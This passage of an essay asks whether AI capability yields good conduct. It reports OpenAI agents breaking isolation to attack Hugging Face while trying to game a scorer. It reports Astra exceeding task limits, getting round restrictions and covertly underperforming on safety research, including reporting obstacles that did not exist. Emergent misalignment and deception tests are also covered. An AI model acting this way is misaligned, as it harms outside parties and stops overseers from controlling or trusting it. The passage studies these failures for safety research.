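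Astra often asked for permission before attacking, which neither older model did. It received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, and sometimes treated this as approval even after noting in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document published with the model, adds that in a subset of runs Astra always considered the limits of its task but often exceeded them. In terms of Rest's four components, this looks like good moral sensitivity with weak motivation.

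Astra misbehaved much less often when its instructions were clearer. In an earlier count that OpenAI published, it misbehaved in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 (0.4%) when they more explicitly ruled it out. The 12% is far below the 29.2% that AISI reported later that month, so neither is a fixed property of the model.

AISI's main reservation is that Astra often considered whether its surroundings were simulated, and sometimes correctly identified flaws in the simulation. If Astra attacks only targets it correctly believes are fake, the results are much weaker evidence of what it would do to real targets. But other companies' models have wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated and then attacked it, so a model's belief that nobody will get hurt offers limited protection.

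### The Hugging Face incident

Two months before AISI's report, OpenAI agents had attacked a real company, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, investigated the attack with Redwood Research in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). In July 2026, OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of skill at breaking into software. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, and some had tasks that were impossible because of errors in the test. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 took part in the attack.

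METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the automated scorer worked so that they could trick it. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), they already had a universal way to cheat within four hours. They kept going because they thought the scorer would check how they had obtained their answers. METR believes OpenAI hadn't implemented any such check, so the agents could have cheated successfully without attacking anyone.

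The incident required a lot of ability, some of which came from cooperation. Some agents ran experiments that risked failing their own task to get information for the others, and the group reached milestones that no agent could have reached alone. A group can therefore succeed more often even if none of its members becomes more capable.

Ability doesn't explain why the agents took part in the attack. METR found agents that recognised it was outside their assigned task and joined anyway, similar to how some psychopathic people seem to know what is wrong without caring. But another agent declined because it judged the activity malicious, according to a passage quoted in a reader's comment on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*.

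The incident also has no comparison group, so we don't know what equally capable models would have done after different training, or what these agents would have done if all their tasks had been possible. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists questions METR wants investigators to answer in such cases, including whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour. Training that rewards an agent for passing tests without reliably penalising cheating could easily produce this sort of persistence, but nobody has shown that it did so here.

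### OpenAI's report on its own models

In September, OpenAI reported that Astra behaves much better than Sol, one of the models that had been running on ExploitGym in July. The table shows some of the tests in the system card.

| What OpenAI counted | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Attacking a planted target outside the assigned task | 55.4% | 0% |
| Working around a warning or access restriction | 64% | 19% |
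| Trying to get round a safety reviewer's refusal | 5% | 0% |
| Following improper instructions on a message board | 52% | 0% |
| Causing an unintended harmful outcome in office tasks | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| Serious misbehaviour in simulated coding work at OpenAI | 0.135% | 0.063% |

The first row is the hardest to explain by ability. OpenAI took some of the most difficult ExploitGym problems and added a second, easier target that a well-behaved agent should leave alone. It counted every attempt on the easier target, whether or not it succeeded. Astra is better at hacking than Sol, yet it made no attempt on that target, even though it solved only 1.3% of the assigned problems. Astra must be much less willing than Sol to cheat in this situation.

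A developer has an interest in finding that its new model behaves better, and it may have unintentionally chosen tests that favour that model. OpenAI built the planted-target test after an incident involving Sol, and a test designed around one model's known failures will usually make a different model look good. However, the tests in the second and third rows didn't exist until Astra's training was over, so OpenAI can't have trained Astra on them.

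Some of the improvement may come from greater competence. The office tasks included ambiguous instructions and files that were easy to confuse, so an agent could send private data to the wrong person by mistake. Sol took destructive actions in 2.9% of these tasks and Astra in none, but Sol may have been careless rather than ruthless.

A model may also behave well because it suspects a test. In the simulated coding work, Astra's written reasoning showed this suspicion in 9.6% of cases, compared with 2.8% for Sol. When OpenAI excluded the tasks where either model had expressed it, Astra still had 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. But a model can suspect a test without writing so, and Astra has more control over its written reasoning than Sol does. Financial Express reports that when researchers told the models to modify their reasoning in some way, Astra complied in 60.9% of cases at one length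 of reasoning and Sol in 16.1%.

Apollo Research, an outside organisation that tests models for deception, also found a large improvement. In a simulated research task, Sol falsified data labels in 36 of 100 runs and Astra in 17 of 10,000. But Apollo warned that such low rates are weak evidence about Astra's alignment, because the testing period was short and Astra often mentioned that it was being tested.

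### Better, worse, then about the same

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) attributes Astra's better conduct to changes in training, from the choice of pretraining data to how OpenAI graded the model during reinforcement learning. The system card's results for the three GPT-5.6 models provide some support for this, which OpenAI doesn't mention. On HealthBench Professional, OpenAI's test of how well models help clinicians, Luna scored 55.7, Terra 57.7 and Sol 60.5. Yet Sol's rate of harmful outcomes in the office tasks was 18.8%, close to Luna's 19.7% and higher than Terra's 13.5%. Three models are too few to establish a rule, and a medical test is only a rough measure of capability, but these results show no sign that greater capability brought an improvement like Astra's.

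OpenAI planned to release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October 2026 but then decided not to. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, which relays a *Wall Street Journal* report, the model had become better at complex tasks but worse at staying within the limits users set. It sometimes carried on without asking for permission, used outside tools when this could be unsafe, and gave less reliable accounts of what it had done.

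Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the newspaper that the model had improved on "model laziness", or stopping before a task is complete. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* presents this as a trade-off between persistence and staying within bounds. An agent has to keep working after the first error message to be useful, but if it treats every obstacle as a problem to solve, it will also try to get around a locked account. Training that makes a model more capable could therefore make its conduct worse, unless the model also learns which obstacles to respect.

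OpenAI seems to think the later stages of training caused the problem. According to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, the company will keep the same base model and use reinforcement learning to reward the right behaviour. It has since released GPT-6.2 Astra, which it judged similar to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, argues that similar scores are a bad sign, because he expects tests to become more misleading as models improve. GPT-6.2 Astra did show more awareness of being tested than its predecessor.

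Across these releases, OpenAI's models became more capable, but their conduct improved in some releases and worsened in others. We wouldn't expect this if capability were the main cause of good conduct. But OpenAI also changed the training each time, so we can't tell from these releases what effect capability has by itself.

### Does reasoning make a model less generous?

Economic games come closer to isolating one ability. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) compares models that answer at once with models that reason first. In one game, four players each decide whether to keep their points or put them into a common pot, which the experimenters double and share equally among all four. If each player starts with 100 points and everyone contributes them all, each ends up with 200. But a player gets back only 50 points from her own contribution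 of 100, so she earns more by keeping her points, whatever the others do.

The prisoner's dilemma is a two-player game with the same temptation. The table shows how often each model cooperated in 100 attempts at each game.

| Models compared | Common pot, without and with reasoning | Prisoner's dilemma, without and with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and o1 | 96, 20 | 95, 16 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash and Flash Thinking | 100, 2 | 96, 3 |
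| DeepSeek-V3 and R1 | 23, 0 | 3, 0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking off and on | 99, 93 | 100, 96 |

Cooperation fell in every pair in the table, but the first three pairs compare separate models with different training. OpenAI trained o1 by reinforcement learning to solve problems, which may have taught it to look for the highest-scoring answer as well as to think longer. The Claude 3.7 Sonnet pair compares one model with extended thinking off and on, so it best isolates the effect of extended thinking. It also shows by far the smallest fall among the models that cooperated to begin with.

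Reasoning can still change a model's behavior substantially without any new training. When Li and Shirado prompted GPT-4o to work through the decision in 15 steps, its cooperation fell from 96% to 33%. GPT-4o wrote the list of steps itself, and in one five-step example the last step was to consider uncertainty and "ensure self-interest". A player trying to ensure her self-interest will usually keep her points, regardless of the number of steps. The content of a model's reasoning may matter more than its length. In Section 1, Reblitz-Richardson's test model cheated less when it could think about the stakes before acting.

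Keeping your points in such a game isn't clearly wrong, since nobody has promised anything, but it is short-sighted if the same players will meet again. Li and Shirado had groups of four play ten rounds, telling them only that future interactions were uncertain. All-GPT-4o groups averaged 3,932 points, and all-o1 groups averaged 740. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o by benefiting from GPT-4o's contributions. As the game went on, GPT-4o contributed less and o1 contributed somewhat more.

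The reasoning models were also often less willing to pay to punish players who had treated others badly. When they were only onlookers, GPT-4o punished these players in 98% of trials and o1 in 59%. DeepSeek's reasoning model, by contrast, punished slightly more, so this finding is less general than the fall in cooperation. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and later ones may play differently because of their training.

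### When bad training spreads

A more direct way to test whether capability guarantees good conduct is to change a model's training while leaving its ability the same. Jan Betley and colleagues came close to doing this in 2025. They fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained the finished model further) on 6,000 examples of an assistant answering coding requests with insecure code and not mentioning the flaws. The examples contained no discussion of ethics. Afterwards, the model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time on a selected set of questions unrelated to code, including some answers that said AI should enslave humanity. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers. Betley's team called this effect emergent misalignment.

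Fine-tuning on bad code might also have made the model less intelligent, but this is unlikely to explain the hostile answers. For their best control, the team trained another copy on the same insecure code but changed the requests so that the user asked for it to teach a computer security class. That copy gave almost no hostile answers. Both copies learned to produce the same code, so any loss of ability should have been about equal. The main difference was whether the assistant in the examples was deceiving someone.

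Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, examined how fine-tuning a model on a narrow task can make it behave worse elsewhere. They tried several training schedules but found no strong example of one that taught the task equally well while keeping the model better behaved elsewhere. They also found that fine-tuning changed the numbers a model computes internally as it reads a question, and that the changes were similar for the training examples and for unrelated questions. This would help explain why training on one subject affects answers about another.

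The damage is broad but uneven. Zhang and colleagues could partly predict where it would appear from the model's internal values before fine-tuning, so whatever makes some questions more vulnerable than others seems to be present by the end of pretraining.

These results are strong evidence against the sufficiency version of the claim. If training on 6,000 examples can turn a well-behaved model into a hostile one of roughly the same ability, its ability can't have been what kept it well behaved. The results also suggest that misconduct spreads from one situation to another more readily in models than in children. Hartshorne and May found that a child who cheated on one test was often honest on the next, but a model that learns one form of deception may start to misbehave in unrelated conversations.

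### Could more capable models improve the conduct of others?

Capability may still help indirectly. A model has to understand a complicated rule before it can follow it, and more capable models generally follow complex instructions more accurately. OpenAI gave its models a written policy on when to ask for a user's approval and repeated the office tasks. Sol's rate of harmful outcomes fell from 18.8% to 8.0%. But Luna, the weakest of the GPT-5.6 models, benefited at least as much. Its rate fell from 19.7% to 7.2%, so understanding a policy of this kind evidently doesn't require the most capable model.

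Capable models can also do research on how to train other models. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), a team from the Anthropic Fellows Program asked AI agents to reduce ten kinds of bad conduct in a target model, including deception and sycophancy. The agents proposed training methods and data, and their best methods significantly reduced all ten failures while largely preserving the model's general capability. The improvements also appeared on a benchmark that the agents hadn't trained for, in longer conversations, and in models up to 4.7 times larger than the target.

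This is the reverse of emergent misalignment, because training improved the models' conduct while their ability stayed much the same. The automated researchers had to be capable to find the methods, so the experiment is evidence that capable AI can help people produce better-behaved models. It doesn't show that capable models behave better themselves.

The agents' best methods also beat those of 28 experienced human researchers. The comparison is somewhat uneven, because each person had at most eight hours and one chance to propose a method, while the agents were judged on their best methods. More importantly, all ten failures already had public benchmarks, so the agents could see whether a change had worked.

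Many alignment problems have no such test. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that much of alignment work consists of vague tasks whose results people can't easily check, such as judging whether the evidence for a model's safety is good enough. AI systems doing this work could make systematic errors that neither they nor their supervisors notice. A company could then release a badly behaved model, wrongly confident that it was safe, even if the AI systems had done their best.

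More capable models may not always do their best. OpenAI researchers noticed that Astra sometimes abandoned working solutions on safety tasks and reported obstacles that didn't exist or that it had caused itself. They then gave it matched coding tasks, describing some as safety research and others as capabilities research. According to OpenAI's account, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, Astra met about 10% of the scoring criteria on the safety versions and about 16% on the others. Sol hadn't shown this pattern. AISI's tests before the release had found no sabotage of safety research, so the problem is evidently easy to miss.

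Marcus Williams, whom thezvi also quotes, sees no evidence that Astra was underperforming strategically. He thinks it may treat safety tasks as suspicious, because they often involve deliberately provoking bad behaviour, and hold back instead of refusing openly. An instruction to be careful widened the gap by half, which would fit this explanation. If he is right, training Astra to avoid dubious work has also made it worse at AI safety research.

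## Can an AI system be taken through stages of moral development?

Section 9 described training that turned a well-behaved model hostile and other training that improved badly behaved models, both with little change in ability. Developers can therefore try to teach good conduct directly instead of waiting for it to come with greater ability. But if Piaget and Kohlberg were right about children, the order in which developers teach it may matter.

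In 2008, the AI researchers Ben Goertzel and Stephan Vladimir Bugaj proposed an order of moral stages for machines. They did so at a workshop that followed AGI-08, the first conference on artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that can handle as wide a range of problems as people can. The table condenses the version in Goertzel and Pitt's *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness* (2012).

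| Stage | Thinking it requires | What the system can do |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-ethical | Piaget's infantile stage up to early concrete operations | Show empathy now and then, but without consistent regard for others' rights, intentions or feelings |
| Conventional | Concrete operations | Appreciate the Golden Rule, fairness and law, and empathise mainly with those who resemble it |
| Mature | Formal operations | Work its principles into a logical system, and use reason to extend empathy to unfamiliar people and to decide when to follow it |
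| Enlightened | "Reflexive" thought, about its own thinking | Do without moral certainty, recognise its own biases and revise even its deepest beliefs |

The middle column comes from Piaget, except for the reflexive level, which Goertzel and Bugaj added. The emphasis on justice and logical judgment comes from Kohlberg. The mature stage contains a conflict between the social contract and universal principles, which are Kohlberg's Stages 5 and 6. The empathy and concern for particular relationships come from Gilligan.

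Goertzel and Bugaj thought that a system had to combine reasoning and empathy to reach the mature stage. Suppose an AI system helps to run a hospital ward. If it responded only to distress, it would call off a child's injection as soon as she cried, and it would give too little weight to patients on other wards, whose distress it never observes. If it only reasoned from rules, it might schedule every treatment fairly but never notice that an old man is frightened at night.

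Goertzel and Pitt later extended the combination to six kinds of memory. Four correspond roughly to Rest's components. Attentional memory helps a system notice moral considerations, declarative memory holds the principles it reasons from, intentional memory manages its goals, and procedural memory holds habits of acting well. A system with only declarative memory would argue well about morality but might fail to notice moral considerations, manage its goals or act well.

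They also recommend teaching a system to share with its peers before teaching it about justice in the abstract. Otherwise it would have principles it couldn't connect to its experience. Bugaj and Goertzel, in *Five Ethical Imperatives and their Implications for Human-AGI Interaction*, likewise want a system to see examples of its principles in what it does and observes. Language models learn in nearly the opposite order, reading arguments about justice in pretraining before they interact with anyone.

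The theory is hard to test because opposite behaviors can fit the same stage. A pre-ethical system may be radically selfish, radically selfless or neither, and a conventional one may show its appreciation of law by systematically obeying or disobeying it. Goertzel and Pitt planned to have human players teach characters in a virtual world, but the goals they had given those characters, such as keeping up their energy and seeking company, weren't chosen to make them behave well.

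*The General Theory of General Intelligence* (Goertzel, 2021) keeps the four stages, calls the last one "reflective", and connects it to GOLEM, a design for a system that rewrites its own program. One part of GOLEM searches for better programs, another predicts each one's results, and a third scores those results against the system's goals. Goertzel hopes that such a system would keep its original goals as it became more intelligent.

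This hope conflicts with the last stage, which requires openness to changing one's deepest moral beliefs. Goertzel describes a fixed version of GOLEM, in which the part that scores results never changes, and an adaptive version, in which every part can change. The fixed version should be easier to prove safe, but it could hardly revise moral beliefs that its designers had built into its goals. The adaptive version could revise those beliefs, though possibly for the worse.

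### Learning right from wrong as infants learn to talk

The philosopher Peter Railton, whose view of superintelligence came up in Section 7, also starts from children but does without stages. Railton (2020), in *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial*, compares moral learning to language learning. Infants get little explicit instruction in grammar, yet they pick up the structure of a language by predicting what they will hear and noticing when they are wrong. He thinks they learn to respond to harm, need and intention in much the same way:

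1. An infant is curious. She forms expectations even when nothing she wants depends on them, and pays more attention when they fail.
2. She trusts her senses and the people around her by default. If she waited for proof that they were reliable, she could never collect any. Experience then makes her trust more selective.
3. Other people matter more to her than anything else in her surroundings, so she has to predict them. By nine months she can work out someone's goal from what he does. Later she learns that people may want or believe things that she doesn't.
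4. She watches how people treat one another, which helps her decide whom to learn from.
5. She cooperates by default. In their second year, children will try to help a stranger finish a task without any promise of a reward, and after working with a partner they share what they gain.

Railton thinks adults still use these models of people when they make moral judgments. His evidence includes informal polls of his students at the University of Michigan. In one case, you can save five workers from a runaway trolley only by beckoning a man onto the track, where his body will stop it. Between 60% and 70% said you shouldn't beckon him. In another, you wave the five workers off the track, but the same wave brings another man onto it. Between 70% and 90% said you should wave.

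In both cases a gesture trades one life for five, so physical force can't explain the difference. Most students said they would trust a roommate less if he had beckoned, but that waving would make no difference. Railton suggests that they judged each act partly by imagining what kind of person would do it. But they may just distrust anyone who does what they have called wrong, and Railton accepts that the polls are only suggestive.

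On this account, an AI system could begin by predicting what people will do in the next second, then the next minute, and go on to work alongside them. A self-driving car merging at rush hour, for example, must work out what other drivers intend and when to give way. Railton thinks the system would need to model other people's goals and give those goals some weight of their own when it decides what to do, but he doesn't think it would need feelings.

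Training a system to predict people rewards it for knowing what they want, but not for giving those wants any weight. In Railton's account, infants give them weight because they cooperate by default from the start. Designers would have to build something similar into an AI system. Language models are a partial test of this, because they learn by predicting human writing. The research in Sections 8 and 9 suggests that they learn a great deal about moral norms this way and can still act against them. This is roughly what we would expect if prediction had taught them to understand people without disposing them to cooperate. But Railton could reply that they have had only half of the education he recommends, because they have mostly read about people instead of working with them.

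Railton agrees with Goertzel and Bugaj that practical experience should come before abstract principles. But Goertzel and Bugaj think a system that can't reason formally will remain at the conventional stage however much experience it has, while Railton thinks good moral judgment is mostly the same intuitive skill that infants begin to acquire, applied to more situations. If he is right, a system with wide social experience should judge everyday cases well even if it is poor at moral philosophy.

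### Training straight for Stage 6

In the 2026 workshop paper *Vertical Moral Growth for Robust Alignment*, Endo skipped the lower stages and trained models to answer at Kohlberg's Stage 6. GPT-4o wrote 50 dilemmas in Japanese, on subjects from environmental justice to AI governance. For each dilemma, Endo collected a model's ordinary answer and a rewritten answer that appealed to universal principles. Experts checked the rewritten answers.

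The training had two steps. Supervised fine-tuning adjusts a model's parameters to make it more likely to produce the example answers, here the Stage 6 ones. Direct preference optimization uses pairs of answers to the same question and makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one. In this study, the preferred answer was the Stage 6 version and the rejected one was the model's original answer.

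Endo then gave the models two tests. In one, the models responded to 20 new dilemmas, and two trained reviewers scored the answers on Kohlberg's scale. In the other, Endo used 40 prompts to assign the model a persona that was allowed to deceive and to request things like a plan to "eliminate human interference". Reviewers counted an answer as deceptive if it went along with the request by planning deception or manipulation.

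| Model | Average stage, before and after | Deceptive answers, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (Japanese) | 4.7, 6.0 | 62.5%, 12.5% |
| GPT-4o (English) | 4.9, 6.0 | 45%, 22.5% |
| Llama3-70B | 5.1, 5.6 | Stayed high (87.5% after) |
| Llama3-3B | 5.0, 5.8 | Stayed high (75% after) |
| Qwen3-32B | 4.8, 5.7 | 22.5%, 37.5% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 4.5, 5.8 | 40%, 50% |

The stage scores rose in every case, even for a model with only 0.6 billion parameters. None of the men in Kohlberg's twenty-year study had reached Stage 6 by their thirties under the revised scoring. The models' scores therefore seem much more likely to reflect how an answer sounds than moral reasoning that such a small model learned from 50 examples.

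The deception test also measured text, since the models wrote plans that nobody carried out. It still comes closer to conduct than the dilemmas do, because agreeing to help with a harmful plan is itself a kind of act. But developers already train models to refuse such requests, and a model could become better at refusing without becoming more honest when it has a task of its own. Endo didn't measure how well the reviewers agreed on what counted as deceptive.

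Endo describes the three results as success for GPT-4o, resistance for Llama and a "perverse effect" for Qwen, which he says learned to justify deception with ethical language. The fall for GPT-4o in Japanese is too large to be chance. Its fall in English is less certain (*p* is about .06 on the test Endo uses), and the rise for Qwen3-32B could easily be chance (*p* = .22). The passage he quotes from Qwen3-32B recommends building influence on respect for all life and promoting ethical AI in collaboration with humans. Taken alone, this passage could qualify as the "ethical reframing" that his criteria count as non-deceptive.

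The models were also trained differently. Endo fine-tuned GPT-4o through OpenAI's service, which he infers adjusts all of a model's parameters. He trained the others with a method that leaves the original parameters unchanged and adds a small number of new ones. He thinks this explains most of the difference in results. GPT-4o was also trained on its own writing, because it had written the Stage 6 answers.

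Even the clearest result doesn't show that Stage 6 was the right target, because no models were trained on anything else for comparison. Training GPT-4o on 50 Stage 4 answers about obeying the law might have reduced its deception just as much. The paper also needs checking because Endo says he used AI tools for drafting and for the literature review, and notes in the reference list describe two entries as "plausible". He cites one of them for the claim that AI should follow human moral development.

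### Rewarding the reasoning

Fine-tuning on examples can teach a model to repeat answers without learning the principle behind them. In *MoralReason*, An and Du (2025) tried to avoid this by rewarding a model for its reasoning as well as its choice. They used 680 two-choice dilemmas on which human annotators had disagreed. Claude Sonnet 4 reasoned about each dilemma as a utilitarian, a deontologist (someone who judges acts by duties) and a virtue ethicist (someone who asks what a good person would do), which produced 2,040 worked examples.

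They then trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, by reinforcement learning. The model wrote several answers to each question, a program scored them, and training made the answers that beat the group's average more likely. An answer earned points for choosing the action that fitted the selected moral theory and for reasoning in that theory's terms.

On dilemmas that the model hadn't seen in training, its alignment score rose by 0.757 for utilitarianism and by 0.450 for deontology. This doesn't mean that it made the utilitarian choice 76 percentage points more often. An and Du first calculate *s*, the share of a theory's recommended actions that the model chooses, and then compare the three theories:

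**alignment score = e<sup>s/τ</sup> for one theory ÷ the sum of e<sup>s/τ</sup> for all three**

Here τ is a number the researchers choose, and a small τ magnifies differences. Suppose a model picks the utilitarian action 80% of the time and the actions that the other two theories recommend 60% of the time each. Its utilitarian score is 0.38 if τ is 1 and 0.79 if τ is 0.1, even though its choices are the same. By this formula, a change in a model's choices could raise its score by 0.757 only if τ was below 0.5. The gain shows that the training carried over to new cases, but not how often the model's choices changed.

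The new cases were also similar to the earlier ones, since they came from the same collection and again offered two actions. In the evaluation set, the first action was the deontological one about 75% of the time, so a model could match most of the deontological labels by always choosing the first action. Still, the test prompts didn't tell the model which theory to apply, so any preference it showed must have come from training.

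*MoralReason*, like most of the research in Section 8, tests a model's choices in written scenarios. It also makes moral growth seem a less natural idea for AI, because An and Du could make the same model more utilitarian or more deontological by changing the reward. Neither change moves the model up Kohlberg's scale, since people at his highest level can argue either way.

### Does the route matter?

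Endo assumes that a model can learn the highest stage of moral reasoning from examples. Kohlberg would have doubted this, because he thought people reach a new stage after facing conflicts they couldn't resolve with the reasoning of the previous one. Endo's models were given lower-stage answers marked as worse, with no explanation of what was wrong with them. They also didn't have to agree on rules with equals, which Piaget thought drove children's moral development.

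But children may go through the stages in order only because of what they lack at each age. A six-year-old has a short memory and has never dealt with a court, whereas a language model has read about thousands of court cases. Students have to learn addition before algebra, because algebra uses it, but they can learn that the earth goes round the sun without first believing the opposite. Moral development could resemble either case. As argued in Section 3, nobody can judge a norm by a principle without first having the idea of a norm, but a model has probably encountered that idea in pretraining, before anyone shows it a Stage 6 answer.

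An experiment could separate these possibilities by training several copies of one model on the same examples in different orders. Some copies would get the examples in order from Stage 2 to Stage 6, and others would get them shuffled or in reverse. All of them would finish with the same Stage 6 examples, since models tend to be influenced most by their most recent training examples. Another group would get only Stage 6 examples, with the same total amount of training. Ideally, the experiment would start with a small model whose pretraining text contained little abstract moral argument, because an ordinary model's pretraining text already includes Stage 6 reasoning.

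Starting with easy material may also help a model learn harder material in any subject. Another group should therefore get the examples ordered from the simplest language to the most complex, regardless of stage. If the staged group also did better than this one, the order of the moral stages would probably be the reason.

The copies would probably all write good Stage 6 answers by the end, so the comparison should focus on conduct. The researchers could use the games from Section 1, in which models announce a move and then choose one in private. They could also use cases where the usual argument leads to the wrong answer, such as a version of the Heinz dilemma in which the druggist offers the medicine for free. If the staged copies kept their word more often and were harder to mislead, going through the stages would matter for AI. If all the groups did equally well, that would count against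 staged training for models like these, but not against Kohlberg's account of children, who don't read huge amounts of text before their moral development begins.

Neither Endo nor An and Du compared training orders, and the proposals by Railton and by Goertzel and his colleagues are not experiments. Ordering the training texts would also test only part of Piaget's and Railton's ideas, because both thought that children learn by dealing with people. To test that, one copy of a model could play hundreds of games in which it had to negotiate the rules with other players and would lose partners if it cheated. A second copy could train on the transcripts, which would expose it to the same arguments without that risk.

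Some groundwork for such a test exists. An and Du describe work by Tennant and colleagues (2024), who trained language models with moral rewards in games such as the repeated prisoner's dilemma and found that the effects carried over to similar games. An and Du think the training and test games were too alike to show much about generalisation. The players who negotiated their rules would therefore have to do a very different task afterwards, such as office work in which they could mislead a customer.
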